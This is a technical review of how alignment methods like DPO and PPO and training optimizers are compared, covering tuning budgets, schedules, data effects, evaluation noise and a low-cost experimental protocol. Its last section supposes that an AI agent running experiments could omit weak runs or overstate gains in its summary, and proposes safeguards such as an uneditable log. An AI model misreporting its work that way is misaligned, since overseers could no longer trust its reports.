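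Muon, Soap and Kron, which multiply gradients by matrices, did remain faster than AdamW, which scales each entry separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast on models up to 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.2 billion, the speedup of Muon and Soap fell to 1.1 times, and Muon averaged 67.0% on ten language benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

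Later work suggests that the decline came partly from the new optimizers' own settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used a different rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for model size. With this rule, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. With another plausible rule, Muon's speedup at that size fell below 1.1 times. A method tuned on small models can therefore lose its advantage on larger ones because its settings no longer suit the model size.

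*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speedup of about 10% for standard Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, a version that holds the norms of weight matrices constant instead of using weight decay, was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH still finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although both runs used hand-chosen settings.

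Matrix-based optimizers also came out ahead in other recent language modelling benchmarks, according to the review in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). Some optimizers may be useful even if their best score is no better. *OmniOpt* (2026) notes that methods that adjust the learning rate automatically may work over a wider range of settings but still perform worse than a well-tuned fixed schedule.

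The gains also depend on the task. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals on four tasks. No rival beat AdamW on two of the tasks, and on a third the winning margin was a negligible 0.003 to 0.006 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. On the fourth, a language dataset, Muon and another matrix-based optimizer clearly beat AdamW, by six to seven points of perplexity.

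## Do gains from better data and online training survive the same controls?

Developers can also improve a model without changing DPO's loss, by choosing better preference pairs or by training on answers the model generates during training. Some of these changes have had a larger effect than switching between well-tuned DPO variants, but they introduce other confounds. A larger dataset means more updates at a fixed number of epochs, and training on newly generated answers can take many times as much compute as DPO.

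### Better data against a better algorithm

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of changing the data and changing the algorithm. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Meta's Llama 2, and averaged scores over six categories of benchmark. They used both DPO and PPO, the algorithm from the robot experiments above. Here, PPO trains the language model on answers it generates during the run, which are scored by a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs.

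Their summary credits better data with gains of up to 8% and PPO with gains of up to 2.5% over DPO. The two figures have different baselines. The 8% is a gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, where training helped most, while the 2.5% is PPO's lead over DPO in maths. The five datasets on which they ran both algorithms allow a fairer comparison:

| Preference data | Pairs | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
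|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |

The SFT model averaged 56.8. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Under DPO, the average gap between pairs of the four equal-sized datasets was 2.3 points, about three times as large. The datasets ranked in the same order under both algorithms, so the differences between them do not depend on DPO's loss.

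The number of updates doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead either. In an earlier comparison, Nectar, HH-RLHF and StackExchange had between 158,000 and 500,000 pairs, so they had several times as many updates. They scored only 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than in the table, and UltraFeedback still scored higher than all three.

The settings are a bigger concern, because Ivison and colleagues did not retune DPO for each dataset. They tried three learning rates and three values of β in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used one setting throughout. That may have put Nectar and StackExchange at a disadvantage. It is less likely to explain the result for HH-RLHF, which was also used in the pilot runs and still finished 3.2 points behind UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback may have benefited a little because GPT-4 labelled it and also judges AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks.

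### Datasets compared at fixed settings

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open datasets on newer models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same SFT training, then ran DPO on each dataset with all training settings held constant. These are the averages over 14 benchmarks:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
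| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO (a dataset, not the loss) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The first four datasets rank in the same order on both models. The average does not show the large differences between tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9% to 70.7% but lowered its score on a science test by ten points.

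Using the same settings for every dataset does not guarantee a fair comparison. With 8B and 14B models, Mahadik and colleagues found that the best of nine settings on one dataset was the worst on another. TuluDPO may also have had an advantage in this comparison, because it comes from the same project as the SFT data and the training code. The datasets also differ in size, so the number of updates differs too.

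Djuhera and colleagues then looked for faulty pairs. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model's ranking matched the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. They combined the best pairs from all five datasets into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scored higher on key benchmarks. If both were used for the same number of epochs, UltraMix involved less training, so extra training cannot explain its higher scores. The shorter run might explain them, though, because DPO runs can go on for too long. The fairest baseline for UltraMix is therefore a random subset of TuluDPO of the same size.

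The best-controlled evidence for data selection is still the result by Gao and colleagues that removing hard pairs helps even a tuned DPO.

### Sampling answers from the current model

DPO normally trains offline, on a fixed dataset that often contains other models' answers. In online DPO, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and the next update uses that pair. Later answers come from the updated model. PPO is also online, while iterative DPO collects fresh answers only between rounds of training.

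Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a small example to show what can go wrong offline. Suppose the dataset compares only answers A and B, and the reference model never gives a third answer, C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and the current model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

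The loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, however small $a$ is. A model that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss, although nobody has judged C. In online training, the model would soon produce C, and the reward model or the KL penalty could correct it.

The general version of this argument concerns coverage, meaning how well the training answers represent those a model might give. If answers in the dataset come from a distribution $\mu$, coverage of a model $\pi$ is good when this average is small:

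$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reviews a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need this bound to hold for every possible model, whereas online methods need it only for the best one. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not predict how much online training will gain on a real dataset, where a lower learning rate might also keep DPO away from untested answers.

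### Choosing which pairs to label

Online training may produce more candidate pairs than anyone wants to label, so active selection tries to pick the most informative ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method against random selection in online DPO, with the same number of labels and updates. The method chooses prompts for which the model's answers are most uncertain, then pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. The comparison covers four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5.

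Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection. With Qwen3 1.7B and a strong reward model as the judge, active and random selection both won 50 to 60% of comparisons against the SFT model and did not differ significantly. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection.

Active selection did help prevent collapse in one fragile model. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy stayed within about half a point of its starting value. A smaller learning rate might have prevented these collapses without extra computation.

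Even when the two methods share the same settings, their schedules also differ in a hidden way. DPO gives pairs with a large gap in implied reward a small weight if the judge agrees with the model's ranking and a large weight if it disagrees. Active selection therefore changes the size of the updates as well as their content. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so others may do better.

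### PPO's lead and PPO's settings

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with ordinary and iterative DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. On dialogue, DPO averaged 0.611 under a separate reward model, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO closed over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, although its extra rounds also added training and restarts. In direct comparisons between PPO and DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%.

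They also measured how much PPO gained from three additions: normalizing the estimates of how much better each answer did than expected, using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the current one. These are the results on APPS, a programming benchmark, and on dialogue:

| | APPS, introductory problems | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 0.678 |
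| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| + normalization | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| + updated reference | 44.4% | 0.718 |

On APPS, the additions raised PPO's score by 26 points. Without them, PPO would have lost to iterative DPO by 16 points instead of winning. On dialogue, even the basic version of PPO beat iterative DPO, so its lead there does not depend on the additions.

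Some of DPO's worst results look like failed training runs. On CodeContest, a second programming benchmark, DPO wrote meaningless code and solved no problems, while the SFT model it started from solved 15.2%. A DPO run that destroys the model's existing ability is a poor baseline, and a gentler schedule might have avoided the damage.

The safety results show how much DPO depends on its data and starting model. From the original SFT model, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Further SFT on safe answers raised that to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. But PPO scored clearly higher on the helpfulness reward, at 1.69 compared with −2.96 for iterative DPO.

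Ivison and colleagues offer a rough comparison at similar compute. Their DPO runs on UltraFeedback took nine hours, while PPO took 60 to 72 hours, plus about ten for the reward model. When they had PPO generate answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, training took 12 hours with the same number of updates, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, barely above DPO's 61.0. They attribute the drop to answers that were slightly out of date by the time the model trained on them.

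These averages are noisy enough to matter for such small differences. Two apparently identical PPO runs, the one scoring 61.7 and the one scoring 62.2 in the main comparison, differed by half a point, while PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7. A t-test on the five leads still gives a p-value of about 0.04, which suggests a real but small advantage on these benchmarks.

### Comparing methods at the same KL divergence

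A model can earn more reward simply by moving further from its starting point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by working out the most reward any method could gain at a given KL divergence from that starting point.

The derivation starts from the same relation as DPO's loss. If training maximizes the average reward $r$ minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_b$, and $\pi^*$ is the best possible model, then the reward of an answer equals $\lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_b(y)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Averaging this reward over the best model's answers, then over the base model's answers, and subtracting removes the prompt term:

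$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r] = \lambda\left[\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_b) + \text{KL}(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

Computing this limit does not require training $\pi^*$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sampled answers from the base model and weighted them by $e^{r/\lambda}$, which is proportional to $\pi^*/\pi_b$ for a given prompt. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough.

They then compared the limit with DPO, PPO, GRPO and best-of-N. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is an online method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Best-of-N does no training. It generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The table gives the lowest and highest reward gains among the settings tried, with the KL divergence capped at 9.14 for safety and 7.96 for summarization:

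| | Safety, Zephyr 7B | Summarization, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 1.886 to 2.117 | 0.175 to 0.282 |
| PPO | 0.918 to 2.084 | 0.011 to 0.214 |
| DPO | 0.512 to 1.690 | 0.044 to 0.218 |

Tuning budgets were similar, with 18 settings for DPO on each task and 13 or 15 for GRPO and PPO. On safety, GRPO's worst setting beat DPO's best. On summarization, GRPO was still ahead, but DPO matched PPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set aside PPO's two highest summarization runs as too noisy, and its best remaining gain was 0.187, below DPO's.

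The hyperparameter grid for DPO was probably too narrow. DPO's best setting used the lowest learning rate and lowest β in the grid on safety, and the highest of both on summarization. A wider grid might have narrowed the gaps.

PPO and GRPO gave fairly stable results across five seeds each, but the stability check did not include DPO. In that check, PPO had a larger average area under the curve of reward against KL divergence on safety than GRPO (5.0 versus 4.1), even though GRPO reached the higher peak. Two GRPO runs in the sweep with the same listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909 on safety, which suggests noise or unlisted differences between the runs.

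The choice of reward favours the online methods, because PPO and GRPO train on the same reward model that measures their gains, whereas DPO never uses it. Some of their advantage may therefore come from fitting that reward model, and people might not prefer the resulting answers. Best-of-N benefits in the same way. It approached the limit at high KL divergence only by generating nearly 10,000 answers per prompt.

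### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Research on reasoning models has run into similar problems. Papers in this area report gains from new reinforcement learning methods, which train a model on maths or programming tasks with checkable answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published models under common conditions.

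The popular benchmark AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent problems cannot exceed 9.1 points. Either way, a single evaluation could easily create or hide a gain of several points.

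Other evaluation settings mattered about as much. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, another sampling setting, moved them by up to 8. Running one model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Published evaluations used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and from 1 to 64 attempts per problem.

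Under the same conditions, reinforcement learning added little to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning through SFT. The gains fell within the spread of the starting model's own scores. Reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5 Math base models more, but they often still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. SFT on reasoning examples gave more consistent gains, which carried over better to newer problems.

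A gain within the spread of single evaluations can still be real, and averaging repeated evaluations can help detect it. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations per model. This reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. For example, if a model averages 30% and half of the variance comes from differences between problems, its score has a standard error of about 6 points however many times the evaluation is repeated. Repeating the evaluation also doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

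### Which differences recur across studies

UltraFeedback beat HelpSteer in both dataset studies, on three different starting models, possibly because it is larger. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs gave an average score of 61.0, while training on HelpSteer's 9,270 gave 58.0. Five subsets of UltraFeedback with about 10,000 pairs each scored between 57.3 and 58.6, no better than HelpSteer overall. The full dataset has more varied examples, but over three epochs it also gives the model more than six times as many updates as HelpSteer. Training on HelpSteer for about 20 epochs would match the number of updates and help separate the two explanations. The number of updates does not explain UltraFeedback's lead over the other datasets of equal size.

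Online methods also outperformed offline DPO in most comparisons, across several models and tasks. The main exception is summarization, where PPO and DPO performed about equally. Li's online runs add little evidence because they covered only the two smallest models. The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction, ranging from under a point on a broad set of benchmarks to large gaps on programming. On programming, PPO's settings mattered more than the choice between PPO and iterative DPO.

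Extra compute could still explain much of this advantage. Ivison and colleagues could have run DPO about eight or nine times in the time they needed for one PPO run and its reward model. Extra epochs added little in earlier experiments, so they are probably not the best use of that time. A stronger baseline would use it to tune DPO's settings on each dataset, or to generate and label new answers for further rounds of DPO.

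## What should a paper on a new alignment method have to show?

A paper on a new loss function usually claims that the loss improved the model. To support that claim, the paper has to show that the gain didn't come from a better schedule, a larger hyperparameter search or chance. This takes a few extra baselines, an experiment that trains each loss under each schedule, and fuller reporting of the search. A small laboratory could run a reduced version of these experiments for about $1,500 of GPU time.

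### Baselines

Each baseline guards against a specific mistake:

| Baseline | When to include it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with as many trials as the new method | Always | Crediting the loss with the effect of a larger search |
| DPO with the new method's schedule | When the new method uses extra epochs, restarts or a different decay | Crediting the loss with the effect of the schedule |
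| Length-normalized DPO | When the new loss averages over tokens | Crediting a new margin or score with the effect of averaging |
| Longer SFT, and DPO with the same SFT term | When the new loss contains an SFT term | Crediting the preference term with the effect of more imitation |

Giving each method the same number of trials is not enough if the search range suits only one of them. In the 2024 comparison by Meng and colleagues, IPO had more trials than DPO but did badly because most of its β values were far too large. A team should therefore convert β between methods before choosing the ranges. Mahadik and colleagues recommend extending a range if the best value lies at its edge, before treating that value as the optimum.

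The schedule baseline should copy everything that affects the size of the updates, including the clipping threshold and Adam's settings, but it needs its own search over the learning rate and β. Methods that train in rounds need the five-arm design described earlier, which separates the effect of restarts from the effects of extra training, updated references and fresh answers.

Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

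$$L_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{r(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{r(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

With $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the answer's average log-probability per token under the reference model, the same loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)] - \beta[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]\right)$$

LN-DPO is SimPO with a target margin that varies by pair instead of a constant γ. The margin is large when the reference model already favours the chosen answer. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this could make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels. If a new loss averages log-probabilities over tokens and beats DPO but not LN-DPO, the averaging may be the only part that helps.

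All methods should also start from the same SFT model, because the amount of SFT can change their ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations) and then applied each of their eight losses. With 5 to 10% of the data, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. DPO and IPO did best with 1 to 5%. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO at 3% but came last with the full data. The researchers used settings they had tuned on the full SFT model, so some of these changes in ranking may reflect tuning rather than the amount of SFT.

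### Crossing the loss with the schedule

Suppose that a team proposes a new loss together with a three-epoch schedule. It trains DPO and the new loss under both the old schedule and the new one, and searches the learning rate and β separately for each of the four combinations. It then trains each combination's best setting with four new seeds. These are the invented average win rates:

| | One epoch | Three epochs | Effect of the schedule |
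|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.0% | 23.0% | +3.0 |
| New loss | 21.0% | 26.0% | +5.0 |
| Effect of the loss | +1.0 | +3.0 | |

The usual comparison, between the new loss after three epochs and DPO after one, gives a gain of 6.0 points. The main effect of the loss is the average of its effects under the two schedules, $(1.0 + 3.0)/2 = 2.0$. The main effect of the schedule is $(3.0 + 5.0)/2 = 4.0$. Main effects calculated this way always add up to the total gain.

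The interaction is how much more the new loss helps under the longer schedule, $3.0 - 1.0 = 2.0$.

If the standard deviation between runs is σ and each combination has $n$ seeds, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for a main effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With σ at 1.4 points and four seeds per combination, these standard errors are 0.7 and 1.4 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points for the loss's main effect and from −0.7 to 4.7 for the interaction. The team could claim that its loss helps on average over these two schedules, but not that the loss benefits more than DPO from longer training.

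Engstrom and colleagues likewise searched the learning rate separately for each combination of PPO's additions.

A two-by-two experiment needs all four combinations to estimate the interaction between its factors. Li describes the comparison of model size and LoRA as a two-by-two factorial, but the comparison lacks full training at 7B, so it cannot show whether LoRA has the same effect at 7B as at 3B.

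### Changing one component at a time

Most new losses change several parts of DPO at once. SimPO changes three, and the team could test them in steps:

| Loss | Reference model | Averages over tokens | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | No |
| LN-DPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | No | Yes | No |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes |

Each row changes one component of the row above it, so any gain over that row comes from the changed component, given the components already in place. Each row needs its own hyperparameter search. Otherwise, a component may look useless only because the learning rate or β carried over from the previous row no longer suits the loss.

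### Quality, distance and length

A method can also score higher because it moves the model further from the reference or makes it write longer answers. To check for this, the team can plot win rate against KL divergence for every run in the search. The KL divergence is the average of $r(y)$ over answers that the trained model generates, so the plot needs no extra training. If the new loss has a higher win rate at the same divergence, the gain is less likely to come from training that went further.

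A low KL divergence is not an advantage by itself. Among the top 10% of settings in the experiment by Ahrabian and colleagues, DPO had the lowest divergence. They attribute this to the many DPO runs that failed to learn much beyond the SFT model. β is also an unreliable proxy for the divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that ORPO and ASFT can end up far from the reference model even with a high β, because nothing in their losses keeps them close to it.

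The paper should likewise report answer length for more than the best run. LN-DPO gave shorter answers than DPO at its best setting, but Ahrabian and colleagues found that it gave more very long answers across the top quarter of settings.

### Reporting the search

For each method, a paper should list the range searched for each setting, the number of runs and the score of every run, including preliminary runs that influenced the final ranges. Readers can then see whether one method got more tuning runs than another. If the team drew the settings at random, readers can also plot expected validation performance for any smaller number of runs.

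The paper should also state which measure was used to select the settings. Validation loss is a poor choice, and so is reward accuracy, the share of training pairs on which the margin is positive. Mahadik and colleagues found that, among runs with the same β, reward accuracy ranked learning rates in almost the same order as the overall score for the two smallest Qwen3 models (correlations of 0.95 and 1.00), but not for the three larger ones (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11).

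Choosing settings on a single chat benchmark is also risky. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo rating ranked nine DPO settings in similar orders, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. AlpacaEval 2's ranking correlated negatively with all three, at −0.17 to −0.42. A team that chose its settings on AlpacaEval 2 alone could therefore have picked a model that ranked low on the other three. Averaging several chat benchmarks reduces this risk.

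The team should choose the settings on one set of prompts and keep another set for the final test. It should check that different seeds produce different models, because Li's seeds initially had no effect, and then retrain each method with new seeds and run the final test once. It should label each interval in the paper to show whether it covers training runs, prompts, sampled answers or the judge.

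### How existing rules compare

The NeurIPS (2026) checklist covers part of what such a paper should show. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without the checklist before review. It asks researchers whether their paper specifies its hyperparameters and how they chose them, whether it reports error bars and explains which sources of variation they capture, and how much compute each experiment took. It also asks them to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs.

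The NeurIPS checklist has no question about whether the baselines had a comparable hyperparameter search. A team could try one setting for DPO and fifty for its own method, disclose both numbers, and truthfully answer "Yes" to every question about experiments. Researchers may also answer "No" if they give a good reason, such as that computing error bars would take too much compute.

Language processing conferences have used similar rules. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* includes reporting the validation performance for each test result, which would help reveal settings chosen on the test itself. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system, bases its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and the one that grew out of *Show Your Work*.

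AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms from the industry consortium MLCommons, regulates the tuning itself. According to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, which presents its latest results, the benchmark has two tracks:

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What a team submits | A search space, or a list of settings, shared by all tasks | One configuration for all nine tasks |
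| What counts | The best of several sampled settings on each task | The single run, including any time it spends adjusting its own settings |
| Time limit | Standard | 1.5 times the standard |

The self-tuning limit was originally more generous. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) set it at three times the standard.

The two tracks separate questions that comparisons with DPO often conflate. External tuning measures how good a method is after a fixed search, and self-tuning measures how good it is without one. The results can differ. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses the first competition, in which five entries beat the baseline with external tuning, but only the winner was competitive in the self-tuning track. The runner-up in the latest self-tuning results was nominally a newer optimizer, but its settings made it effectively a well-tuned AdamW.

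Researchers could apply both rules to preference optimization. Each method would have a search space fixed in advance, and an organizer would sample five settings from it for each of several models and datasets. A second ranking would use one setting per method for all models and datasets.

AlgoPerf's scoring is harder to copy because a method that narrowly misses a task's target gets no credit. When the organizers made the targets 12% easier, one version of the optimizer Muon rose from sixth place to first. Win rates have no natural target, so comparing them directly would be safer.

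### What controlled studies have cost

The usual objection to all this is cost. Three studies of DPO and its variants give an idea of the range. The prices assume the $3 per GPU-hour that Li uses for Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Study | GPU-hours | Price | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues (2024) | 86,000 | $258,000 | Full grids for three losses on one model |
| Mahadik and colleagues (2026) | 11,849 | $35,500 | 142 DPO runs on eight models |
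| Li (2026) | 235 | $705 | About 240 short runs with fixed settings |

The first figure is probably too high, because Ahrabian and colleagues used older A100 chips. The second leaves out SFT and failed jobs. Evaluation accounts for 3,395 of the second figure's hours, or 29%, partly because Mahadik and colleagues tested each model about ten times during training and used two judges.

The choice of dataset had a large effect on compute. A DPO run with the 4B Qwen3 model took about 99 GPU-hours on Dolci and 8 on UltraFeedback. Dolci has more than four times as many pairs, and the maximum sequence length in its runs was twice as long.

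Tuning can be inexpensive when the runs are short. Li used fixed settings for the 20 losses to avoid a combinatorial explosion of runs. Training each 1.5B model took about 0.3 GPU-hours, and evaluating it took about as long. Trying 12 settings for each loss would have added roughly 135 GPU-hours, or $400, and would probably have revealed that the β used for SimPO was unsuitable and put it at a disadvantage.

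### Short runs and search methods

Researchers can save compute by stopping weak runs early. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking. These are the rank correlations:

| Qwen3 size | Dolci, all eleven benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
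| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

They conclude that rankings become informative after 20 to 30% of training, but the lower end of that range is risky. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 after about 20% of training, then rose to 0.72 at 30%. On Dolci, the chat rankings of the 8B and 14B models after 10% of training also predicted the final ones poorly.

Even so, choosing a setting from a short run on the model being tested can work much better than reusing the best setting from another model. At 4B on Dolci, the setting that led after 30% of training was also the best at the end, while the best setting from the 1.7B model was almost the worst.

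The short runs were the first part of full-length runs, so their learning rates had barely begun to decay. A team should plan the full schedule and pause the run at 30% of the updates, because fitting the whole schedule into those updates would be a different experiment. The short runs also all used DPO's loss. Losses whose gradients shrink at different speeds can change rank later in training, so a team can use early scores to choose settings within a method but not to decide which method is better.

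Mahadik and colleagues also tested whether adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings, beats random search. They fitted four interpolation models to their Qwen3 results on Dolci and simulated the searches on them, with two trials running in parallel and 25 seeds for each search. The searches optimized the average chat score, measured in standard deviations across settings.

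CQR is an adaptive search method that predicts the score of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. With a time limit equal to eight full runs, or about 16 runs' worth of compute, it beat random search under all four interpolation models, with average gains of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. Two other adaptive methods, TPE and BOHB, clearly beat random search under three of the models, and ASHA did so under two.

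Under one of the interpolation models, adaptive methods gained up to 0.20 at 8B parameters and 0.29 at 14B, but almost nothing at 1.7B. With a time limit of one full run, or about two runs' worth of compute, no method clearly beat random search, because time usually ran out before the adaptive choices began.

For a small search, random settings are therefore a reasonable choice. They are also easier to report, since expected validation performance assumes random draws.

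### A minimum version for a small laboratory

A small laboratory could test a new loss on Qwen3 4B with UltraFeedback, starting from a public SFT model. It would train DPO and the new loss under the old and new schedules. A fifth combination, LN-DPO under the new schedule, would test whether averaging over tokens explains the gain. If the new loss does not average over tokens, the laboratory could use the fifth place for DPO with an SFT term or for another ablation. Each combination would take these steps:

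| Step | Training, in full runs | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Start 12 random settings and pause at 30% | 3.6 | 12 |
| Finish the best three | 2.1 | 3 |
| Train the best setting with four new seeds | 4.0 | 4 |
| Total | 9.7 | 19 |

Five combinations would take 48.5 full runs and 95 evaluations. At the rates Mahadik and colleagues recorded, a run takes 8 GPU-hours and an evaluation about 1.2, so the total would be about 390 GPU-hours for training and 120 for evaluation, or roughly $1,500. With an 8B model, the total would be about 1,000 GPU-hours, or $3,000.

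These figures assume that both schedules last one epoch and that an open model judges the answers on the laboratory's own GPUs. If the new schedule lasts three epochs, the three combinations that use it take three times as long to train, and the 4B version costs about $2,900. A commercial judge would add fees.

With a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, this design has about an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of two points, but it would usually miss a gain of half a point. The final test should also use several thousand prompts instead of AlpacaEval 2's 805. Doubling the evaluation budget to allow for this would add about $350.

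If a laboratory can't afford even this, it should drop the ablations before the tuned baseline. Comparing only DPO and the new loss under one shared schedule reduces the cost to about $600. The paper could still report whether the new loss beats a tuned DPO under that schedule, which most papers on new losses leave uncertain.

### Would the result hold for larger models?

Developers may object that tuning a 4B model is not very useful because the best settings change with model size. The Qwen3 experiments support this objection. They also suggest avoiding very small models, whose chat results depended heavily on the judge.

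But a comparison with an untuned baseline has the same uncertainty, and the lack of tuning could also explain its result. Tuning at 4B at least shows whether the new loss helps at that size. The paper should limit its claim to 4B and repeat the main comparison at a second size, with a new hyperparameter search.

The second model size is affordable. On UltraFeedback, a 14B run took about 18 GPU-hours, slightly less than an 8B run. Running the search and the repeats for both DPO and the new loss under one schedule would take about 400 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Results from smaller models can help choose the range of learning rates to search. In a preliminary search by Mahadik and colleagues, the learning rate with the lowest validation loss fell by a factor of about 11 between 1.7B and 14B, so the range for a larger model should extend well below the smaller model's best value.

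If the gain disappears at the second model size, the new loss may still be useful for small models, but two sizes and a few seeds are not enough to establish a trend.

### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents could do much of the work in these experiments, such as writing configuration files, starting runs and collecting scores. Mahadik and colleagues already used generative AI to help prepare job scripts and configuration files, and checked every file by hand. Agents don't make GPU time cheaper, but they remove a practical limit on the number of trials.

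That makes unequal tuning a bigger problem. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An agent that tries 200 settings for a new loss and 12 for DPO, then compares the best score from each, would report an average lead of about 1.6 points even though the new loss is no better.

An agent that runs the experiments would normally summarize them too, and its summary could leave out weak runs or overstate a gain. A team can guard against this by fixing the number of trials for each method in advance and recording every run in a log that the agent cannot edit. A separate program should compute the final table from that log, using new seeds and test prompts the agent has never had access to.
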